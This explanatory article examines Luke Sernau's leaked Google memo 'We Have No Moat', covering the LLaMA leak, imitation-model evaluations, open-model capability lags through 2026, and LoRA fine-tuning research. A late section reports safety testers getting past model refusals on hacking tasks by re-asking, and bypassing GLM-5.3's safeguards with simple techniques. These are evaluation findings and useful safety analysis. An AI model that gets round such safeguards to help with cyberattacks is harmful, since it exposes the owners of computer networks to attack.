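# Luke Sernau's "We Have No Moat" memo: the argument that open-source AI would outcompete Google and OpenAI

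## What did the memo say, and how does its argument run?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo written in spring 2023 by Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. Sernau argued that free language models, which anyone could download and modify, would overtake the proprietary models of Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors, a term Fortune (2023) traced to the investor Warren Buffett.

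*‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, said that Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April and that his colleagues shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks. An anonymous person then put the text on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that they had verified its origin, but that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. They did not name the author, but Bloomberg did within a day. Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg's reporters, and no later statement by him on the subject has surfaced, so the memo is the only evidence of his views.

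Bloomberg dates the memo to early April, but the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April. The body puts the events of early March "barely a month" in the past, which fits the earlier date. Someone probably extended the timeline before the leak, but Bloomberg's date could also be imprecise.

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, so a "13B" model has 13 billion. The first stage of training, called pretraining, is long and expensive and uses very large amounts of text. It produces a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts the model to a task or style, such as answering questions.

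Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer's product or paid interface. Sernau loosely calls open-weight models "open source". *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) lists the freedoms of open-source software as use, study, modification and sharing, but open-weight developers often withhold what outsiders would need for some of these, especially the training data.

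### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta would license them for noncommercial use to researchers it approved case by case. The models were small for what they could do because Meta had trained them on an unusually large amount of text for their size. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13B version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large.

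A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model now available to the public. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "race to the bottom" from maximal control to maximal diffusion.

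Programmers got to work within days. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 (a technique called quantization), which shrinks the 7B model to about 4 gigabytes. The software developer Simon Willison had the model running on his laptop that night, and recorded what followed in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023). By 12 March it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token, and on 13 March it ran on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Sernau, writing a few weeks later, put the Pixel 6 at five tokens per second. If both figures are right, that is a 130-fold speed-up. Also on 13 March, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the 7B model fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions for less than $600.

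Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) give the best first-hand account of one of these projects in *GPT4All*. Between 20 and 26 March they collected roughly a million answers from an OpenAI model, threw out more than half, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the remaining 437,605. Sernau's timeline gives the training cost as $100, which is correct for the final run of about eight hours, but the team had also spent about $800 on rented processors and $500 on OpenAI's fees. Even the larger sum is tiny by Google's standards, though it leaves out LLaMA's pretraining, which Meta had paid for.

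Sernau's dates are less accurate than his prices. He dates GPT4All to 25 March, a day before its makers had finished collecting their data. He dates Vicuna, another LLaMA fine-tune, to 19 March, although the announcement he links to is dated 30 March. The second error matters a little because he labelled a chart to show Vicuna arriving one week after Alpaca, when the real gap was 17 days.

### The argument in six steps

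Sernau did not number his claims. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Open models are closing the quality gap, quickly and very cheaply.
2. Fast iteration on small models beats sheer size.
3. Secrets do not keep, because staff move between companies.
4. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is comparable in quality.
5. So open source, and not OpenAI, is the threat that Google should worry about. OpenAI faces the same threat.
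6. So Google should publish small models of its own and try to own the ecosystem around them, as Meta by accident now did.

In step 1 of the argument, Sernau wrote that outsiders in March and April 2023 were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. His evidence on quality was a handful of comparisons in which human raters or OpenAI's GPT-4 scored small fine-tuned models close to ChatGPT. He granted that Google's models still had "a slight edge".

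Step 2 turns the observation into a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it. It relies on LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. An add-on cost about $100 and took less than a day to train. Sernau thought that contributors could stack them, with one person adding dialogue and the next adding reasoning or tool use, until the combined improvements outweighed a small model's handicap. A company that trains a new large model from scratch loses all such improvements. If step 2 is false, a laboratory with enough money can reopen the gap each time it trains a bigger model, and step 1 describes only a brief success for the hobbyists.

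Step 4 applies only if steps 1 and 2 establish that free models are comparable in quality to paid ones. Sernau states this condition in his summary at the top of the memo. Further down, he asks who would pay for a restricted Google product if there were a free, "high quality" alternative. That is a weaker condition, because a free model can be very good and still plainly worse than the one on sale.

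Step 5 depends on steps 1, 2 and 4 together. Step 3 has a smaller role, answering the objection that Google could protect its lead by publishing less. Step 6 builds on step 5 by adding a claim about platforms. Sernau argued that Google had gained from giving away Chrome and Android because the owner of a platform shapes what others build on it. He thought Meta was now in that position with LLaMA, since outsiders were improving its architecture for free and Meta could use their work in its own products. This last claim could be true even if step 5 is false, because a company may profit from free outside labour whether or not free models threaten it.

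The practical advice was to publish the weights of small versions of ULM, one of Google's in-house models, and to accept some loss of control. Sernau considered that control "a fiction" already, because anyone with a forbidden use in mind could pick a freely available model instead. He listed responsible release among the problems that open source had "obviated" without solving. (Google did start publishing the weights of small models, under the name Gemma, in February 2024.)

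Sernau assumes, almost without saying so, that somebody will keep paying for base models and giving them away, since fine-tuning requires a base model. He comes closest to defending this assumption in a timeline entry for 28 March, when the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch. He concluded that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. However, it still depended on a company with the money for pretraining.

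### Do secrets leave with the staff?

Sernau's third step makes factual claims and draws an inference from them. The claims look sound. He wrote that researchers were leaving Google "on a regular cadence" and that OpenAI in particular kept poaching senior ones. Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast episode recorded just after the leak, also describes a mass exodus of Google's top research talent. Departures have continued at the highest level. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* covers Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's decision to leave and form his own startup.

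The inference is shakier. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI carries know-how from one closed laboratory to another. That reduces Google's lead over OpenAI but doesn't directly help a student with a laptop. To extend the argument to open source, Sernau adds that cutting-edge research had become affordable, so institutions all over the world could explore more ideas than Google could. But this repeats step 2. If the best results require enormous training runs, knowing the methods is of limited use to people who cannot pay for those runs.

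### The precedent from image generation

Sernau expected small outside teams to win because they had just done so in image generation. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and that people could run on their own hardware. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did the same job as a closed service. Outsiders built marketplaces, interfaces and product integrations around Stable Diffusion that DALL-E never got, and DALL-E, Sernau wrote, became "increasingly irrelevant". He thought language models had broadly the same structure, since in both fields LoRA had made fine-tuning cheap and a breakthrough in scale had made capable models manageable. But he wrote that whether language models would go the same way "remains to be seen".

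Usage figures from that year support him on DALL-E. Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day* estimated in August 2023 that tools based on Stable Diffusion had produced 12.59 billion images, about 80% of all AI images, compared with about 916 million from DALL-E 2. The estimate is rough because it applied usage patterns from Midjourney, a closed rival, to Stable Diffusion models on public repositories, but the ratio of nearly 14 to 1 could be far off and still support him.

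The lead did not last. When OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in 2025, users made more than 700 million pictures in about a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. That is roughly three times as many per day as Everypixel Journal had estimated for all the major tools combined. Proprietary models also led on quality. On 19 January 2026 they held the top seven places in the ranking by Arena, a site where users vote on models' output, and a downloadable model from the Chinese company Tencent was eighth. In April an OpenAI model led the same ranking by more than 240 points, the largest gap in its history according to a post hosted by Duke University (2026). Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, an open-weight model from September 2026, ranks 18th on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

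These rankings don't count the people who still run open image models at home, and Sernau's claim was partly about cultural impact, which is hard to measure. But image generation is now a precedent against a lasting win for open models.

In the post that Sernau linked to, Willison observed that language models are much larger than image generators and cost more to build and run. This was also a reason to doubt the parallel from the start, because the burst of work on Stable Diffusion had begun when people could get started cheaply.

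### Two meanings of "open source"

Sernau uses "open source" to mean two things. Sometimes he means hobbyists and academics tinkering with Meta's leaked weights, "ordinary people" with an evening and a good laptop whom nobody would bother to sue over a licence. Elsewhere he means any model that is free to download, whoever made it, as when he says that the modern internet runs on open source.

Sernau's evidence for steps 1 and 2 comes mostly from the hobbyists, but steps 4 and 5 concern paying customers. Many of those customers are businesses, which cannot build products on leaked weights with a research-only licence. Anand and colleagues soon faced this problem with GPT4All, which they had built on LLaMA. It gained over 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in its first week, and they found "massive demand" for a version that people could use commercially. So they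 repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model with a permissive licence. The result did not beat other prominent open models, and they returned to LLaMA for their next version because it was the better base.

The two meanings also lead to different predictions. Google should expect to lose to volunteers with $100 budgets if the threat is a crowd of amateurs. But if the threat is any free model, the dangerous competitor may be another large company that pays for pretraining and gives the weights away. Sernau wanted Google to become something close to that.

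### First reactions

On the day of publication, Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting piece of writing on language models he had seen in a while, and thought the analysis would stand even if the document turned out to be fake. He was slightly more reserved in the discussion that Latent Space hosted. He found the argument very convincing, but said that people tended to hype the open models and that none was quite as good as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that GPT4All's makers had used as a teacher. His explanation of Google's alarm also fits poorly with step 5, because it describes a threat from OpenAI. He said that regular ChatGPT users like himself had largely stopped searching on Google, which makes its money from search advertising.

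Others objected to the framing. Even Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released open models, had repeatedly said that closed models would always outperform open ones, because a closed developer can build on whatever the open community makes. Alessio Fanelli, one of the Latent Space hosts, said that Sernau had focused on having the best model and neglected the product around it, and that few organisations could afford the processors to serve even a free model at scale. His co-host could not see why a company that already held people's email, calendars and documents was panicking.

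The next day, a blog post from the Stanford lab Hazy Research (2023) agreed that the technical moat around AI models was disappearing fast but held that Google's moat in search was real. The writer used ChatGPT regularly but still did not know many people who used Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

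## Were open models really closing the quality gap?

Sernau's evidence that open models were catching up came mostly from three chatbots released between 30 March and 15 April 2023. In each case, a judge had compared the chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's.

Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tune of LLaMA, cost about $300 to train. Its makers used GPT-4 as the judge and reported that Vicuna reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Sernau himself called this method suspect. The percentage depends on how GPT-4 assigns scores, and it doesn't show where Vicuna fell short.

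Human judges compared Koala, a $100 model from the University of California, Berkeley, with ChatGPT. Sernau reported that more than half the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference. This counts every tie in Koala's favor. His statement would be true even if the judges had preferred ChatGPT in 45% of the comparisons and Koala in only 15%, with the rest tied.

Open Assistant, a volunteer project, came closest to parity with ChatGPT. People preferred its answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%, excluding any ties.

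All three comparisons measured which answer a judge liked better. None of them checked the answers against a key.

### A test by Koala's own makers

In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasoning behind the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage, citing the leaked memo as an example of that belief. The paper's eight authors included all seven people who had built Koala.

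"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" studied imitation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alpaca, GPT4All, Vicuna and Koala all relied on it. The researchers collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and fine-tuned three base models on them: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

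To evaluate the models, they had about 70 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which answer came from ChatGPT and which from an imitation model. They also ran the models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. These covered general knowledge and problem solving (MMLU), facts found in Wikipedia (Natural Questions) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

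The crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on every benchmark, training on the general ChatGPT conversations left accuracy flat or made it worse. LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations didn't.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the imitation models copying ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for that imitation model. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how two machine-learning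 methods differ, and both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong, but a rater would have had to know the subject or look it up to notice the errors.

The study's design may also have favored the imitation models. The team removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the comparison left out one of the areas where imitation had failed. GPT-4 was little better as a judge, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. This casts further doubt on Vicuna's 90% figure.

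Still, the ratings reflected some real improvement. The base models often failed to follow instructions at all, while the imitation models stayed on task and learned from ChatGPT to avoid toxic replies. Anyone who tried LLaMA before and after such training would have seen a big improvement for very little money, which probably explains much of the excitement in the memo.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single narrow task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA 13B on those alone. Its score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. A company that needs a model for one well-defined task could therefore get much of what Sernau promised.

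The study was limited to simple fine-tuning, and ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions during training, which would exaggerate its lead. But such exposure couldn't explain why the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from.

Gudibande and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sernau about moats. They thought that companies able to open up a capability gap, through data, computing power or better algorithms, were the best placed to keep an advantage. They saw companies that fine-tuned somebody else's model and hoped their private data would protect them as vulnerable. Sernau's evidence from spring 2023 therefore doesn't support the first step of his argument, because the $100 models had copied ChatGPT's style but gained little of its knowledge.

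### How many months behind?

Open models could still catch up by more expensive means, and since then they largely have, though always with a delay. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, traced the gap from 2023 onwards for SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the memo. For the early period they averaged scores on four benchmarks, with the period's best model set at 100 on each. Meta's Llama-2-70B, which they call the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 in mid-2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the ChatGPT generation, scored 75.7. No open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Llama-3.1-405B scored 86.

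Points on an index mean little to most people, so analysts usually convert them into a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 337 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first public closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

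So the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, and a figure from release day makes open models look closest. The choice of starting event matters too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot was already selling access to the model through its paid interface on 23 October. Twelve of the 64 days were therefore Moonshot's wait before giving the weights away.

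The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over longer periods, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open model as caught up when the older closed model is not significantly better. Its May 2026 analysis found an average lag of four months under this generous rule. The average would have been six months if open models had needed a strictly higher score.

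*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses a different method. It sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks, then measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open model does. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

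Other groups have looked at individual models or at cybersecurity, where the lag matters for safety. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used hacking tasks and simulated network attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, examined that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

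| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since January 2023, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January 2026, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| LessWrong analysis | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong analysis | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
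| AISI | July 2026 | Best open models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first reasoning model | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first strong agent model | 4.8 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, combined index | 3 months |

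(Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Agent models carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.)

The largest difference within a single study is between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones, whose questions testers keep secret. Developers may fail to filter public questions out of their training data, or may train on very similar tasks, and both raise benchmark scores more than they improve the model's other work. Closed developers are tempted to do the same, but Epoch AI thinks open developers plausibly give in more. The LessWrong analysis suggests that large closed laboratories also learn from more business customers and depend less on benchmark scores.

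Part of the difference may be an artefact. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models. Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide for someone choosing a model for real work. Cloutier and colleagues' own experience gives this a little support. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily use, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy.

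Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, warned in the newsletter Interconnects AI that an average can completely hide one very weak result. He suspected that the main Artificial Analysis index had become somewhat unrepresentative, and doubted that open models were closer than ever to closed ones.

### Is the lag still shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues believe open models were closing the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era, open developers took about half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. But the figure for the latest era depends on which closed model they measure from. They chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which an open model matched after 4.8 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on the same tests, and matching it took six months.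 With only three eras, a choice like this can determine whether the pattern holds.

The LessWrong analysis found that open models' lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average lag also rose, from three months to four, but the 90% confidence interval for the earlier figure was 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise may be noise. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

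The lag most likely fell sharply up to early 2025 and has had no clear direction since. By Epoch AI's count, the first open model to match GPT-4 took about 14 months, and few later measurements come near that. Sernau was right that the gap would narrow, but it seems to have settled at several months, and the laboratories that narrowed it had a great deal of money. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), about 230 times as many as Vicuna.

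### Catching up is not overtaking

Open models can trail closed ones by only a short time and still never take the lead. When Llama-3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Sernau predicted that open models would do more than follow closely. To outcompete Google and OpenAI on quality, they would at some point have to be the best available.

Open models have come close to closing the gap at least twice. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama-3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's o1-mini ended the tie that September. Raschka calculated that the same Meta model was 71 days behind on release, so the tie depends on the index. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the main Artificial Analysis index. Willison pointed out that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on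 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, on 58. No open model had scored so highly against the frontier before. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra, one of the models Kimi beat, shared first place on Epoch AI's index that month. By 3 December, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Closed laboratories usually have stronger ones that they haven't released. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open models therefore trail the best models in existence by longer than any figure in the table.

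An open model can be good enough for some purposes without being the best. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis argued that many users care about whether a model has passed some absolute level of usefulness. An experienced programmer who wants to supervise the work closely may get what they need from an open model at last year's standard. This is the best defence of Sernau's "high quality" condition, the weaker of his two versions.

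### Is control over release "a fiction"?

Sernau's claim that Google's control over its models was already "a fiction" is true only if people can use a free model for whatever Google forbids on its own. When open models trail by several months, a company that restricts its newest model keeps the newest abilities from becoming widely available for that long.

AISI treats the lag this way, as time for the people who defend computer networks to prepare. A real case followed in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months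 later. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restriction was worthwhile, but Barry's independent estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 roughly fits that timing.

"A fiction" was therefore too strong, though Sernau had a point about how long control can last. One capable developer can end everyone else's control over a given level of ability by publishing a model's weights. After that, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open models that AISI tested, sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

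Those developers can also delay releasing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release for that reason before.

According to the same report, Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But people who download the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Z.ai's delay, like Anthropic's restriction, only postponed access.

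## Can cheap fine-tuning of small models overtake giant ones?

Sernau expected small models to win over time, as cheap LoRA add-ons accumulated, so the weak results of spring 2023 don't settle whether he was right. Whether small models could win this way depends first on what the add-ons can do.

### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. The model then calculates with W + BA instead of W.

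Suppose d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8. B and A then hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers. Full fine-tuning would train 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, 256 times as many. But LoRA's correction can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, out of a possible 4,096.

Sernau wrote that LoRA shrinks updates by a factor of up to several thousand. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in the Microsoft paper *LoRA* (2021) and achieved a reduction that large on GPT-3. The model's attention matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, so using a rank of 4 made each correction 1,536 times smaller than its matrix. The team also corrected only two matrices per layer, which hold about a sixth of the layer's weights. Together these choices made the update more than 9,000 times smaller than the full model. The file that stores a fine-tuned version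 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Training memory and time fall much less than file sizes do. The processors still have to hold the frozen model, so memory use fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25% faster. The $100 runs of 2023 were probably cheap mostly because the models and datasets were small.

### Do the add-ons stack?

Sernau correctly argued that the sum of many low-rank add-ons need not have low rank. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so a full-rank change to the matrix in the example needs at least 512 rank-8 updates. But a full-rank change doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. A matrix of random numbers almost always has full rank, and adding one with large entries to W would wreck the model.

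Useful changes may need far fewer than 512 updates. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that the changes made by full fine-tuning have ranks 10 to 100 times higher than is typical for LoRA. A few dozen LoRA updates might therefore have enough rank between them, provided that each one helped.

The same study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in two kinds of training. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages, while instruction tuning used much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table gives the best scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

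| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning nearly reached LoRA's best score after a fifth of the data, and its lead grew with further training. In instruction tuning, LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning, but on code it needed a rank of 256 to do so. After four passes through the code dataset, the more usual ranks of 16 and 64 scored 35.8% and 41.7%.

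This supports only part of Sernau's argument. Teaching a model to hold a conversation or use a tool resembles instruction tuning, where LoRA does well. But he also hoped LoRA would let a model absorb "new and diverse knowledge in near real-time" without a full training run. Absorbing new knowledge is closer to continued pretraining, where LoRA does worst.

Stacking also requires that a model keep its old skills while it learns new ones. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved old skills better than full fine-tuning did. After continued pretraining on code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model.

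In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to what Sernau had in mind. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six tasks in succession, merging each finished add-on into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank they tried, and the lowest ranks did worst.

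The two findings on forgetting are compatible. Shuttleworth and colleagues also saw LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning after a single task, even when both methods had learned the task equally well. But LoRA tends to add strong new directions to a weight matrix that are unlike any in the original. These "intruder dimensions" interfere with what the model had already learned. When the researchers shrank the strongest ones in a mathematics model to 30% of their size, a third of the forgetting disappeared and test accuracy fell by only 0.1%. One round of LoRA training does limited damage, but each further round adds more intruder dimensions, and after several rounds the model has forgotten more than it would have under full fine-tuning.

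RoBERTa is about a hundredth the size of the models in the memo, so the effect could be weaker in larger ones. But a single team trained these add-ons one after another. Volunteers working in parallel would have another problem, because each add-on would correct the original model rather than the version others had already changed. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest keeping add-ons separate. That works for a collection of specialized add-ons, but Sernau's argument depends on one model that keeps getting better at everything.

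### Where LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Later results have been more favorable to LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tested it on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. Hu and colleagues had corrected only the attention matrices, which relate the tokens in a text to one another. Thinking Machines Lab found that correcting the other layers too works better, even with the same number of trained parameters. With add-ons on every layer, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the add-ons could store, which agrees with Biderman and colleagues' result for continued pretraining.

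More surprisingly, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A small add-on is enough because each attempt teaches the model only about one bit of information (right or wrong). In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for that model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to hold that information.

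Reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models after Sernau wrote his memo, and reasoning was one of the skills he hoped contributors would add. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts. The company has a commercial interest in fine-tuning, but outsiders can check its results, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how. However, LoRA doesn't reduce the number of attempts a model must make. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per pass. That saving is useful, but it doesn't bring the cost of such a project down to $100.

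### Does faster iteration win?

Even if the add-ons combined without any loss, a small model would catch up with a large one only by improving faster. Say it starts 20 points behind on some test and its community improves it by three points a month. If the large model's owner adds one point a month, the two draw level after ten months, but if the owner also adds three, the small model never catches up. If the owner releases a new model 20 points better within those ten months, most of the community's work will only have kept the gap from growing.

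So speed favours small models only if they can overtake the current large model before the next one arrives. Sernau gave no reason to think that fine-tuning would help small models more than large ones. Hu and colleagues developed LoRA with GPT-3 in mind, because fully fine-tuning a model that large was expensive.

Sernau addressed the problem of new large models by arguing that training one from scratch throws away the improvements to the old one. But those improvements are mostly in datasets and methods, which developers can apply again to a new base model. GPT4All's makers did so within weeks when they moved from LLaMA to GPT-J. The open community also has to start again whenever a better base model comes out, and it has generally been happy to do so.

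The large laboratories also got faster. Sernau had contrasted the weeks open developers needed with the months Google took. In July 2026, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told Lambert in *Open models recap* that a new GPT or Claude now came out about every six weeks.

### What closed the gap instead

Open models caught up by getting bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it is divided into 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. That is still eight times the size of Vicuna. Brand said that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 processors, far more hardware than Sernau's "beefy laptop".

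Thinking Machines Lab's first model, Inkling, has about a trillion parameters, and Lambert reports that the company wants to make it easy to fine-tune. Customers who train small add-ons still benefit from a large base model.

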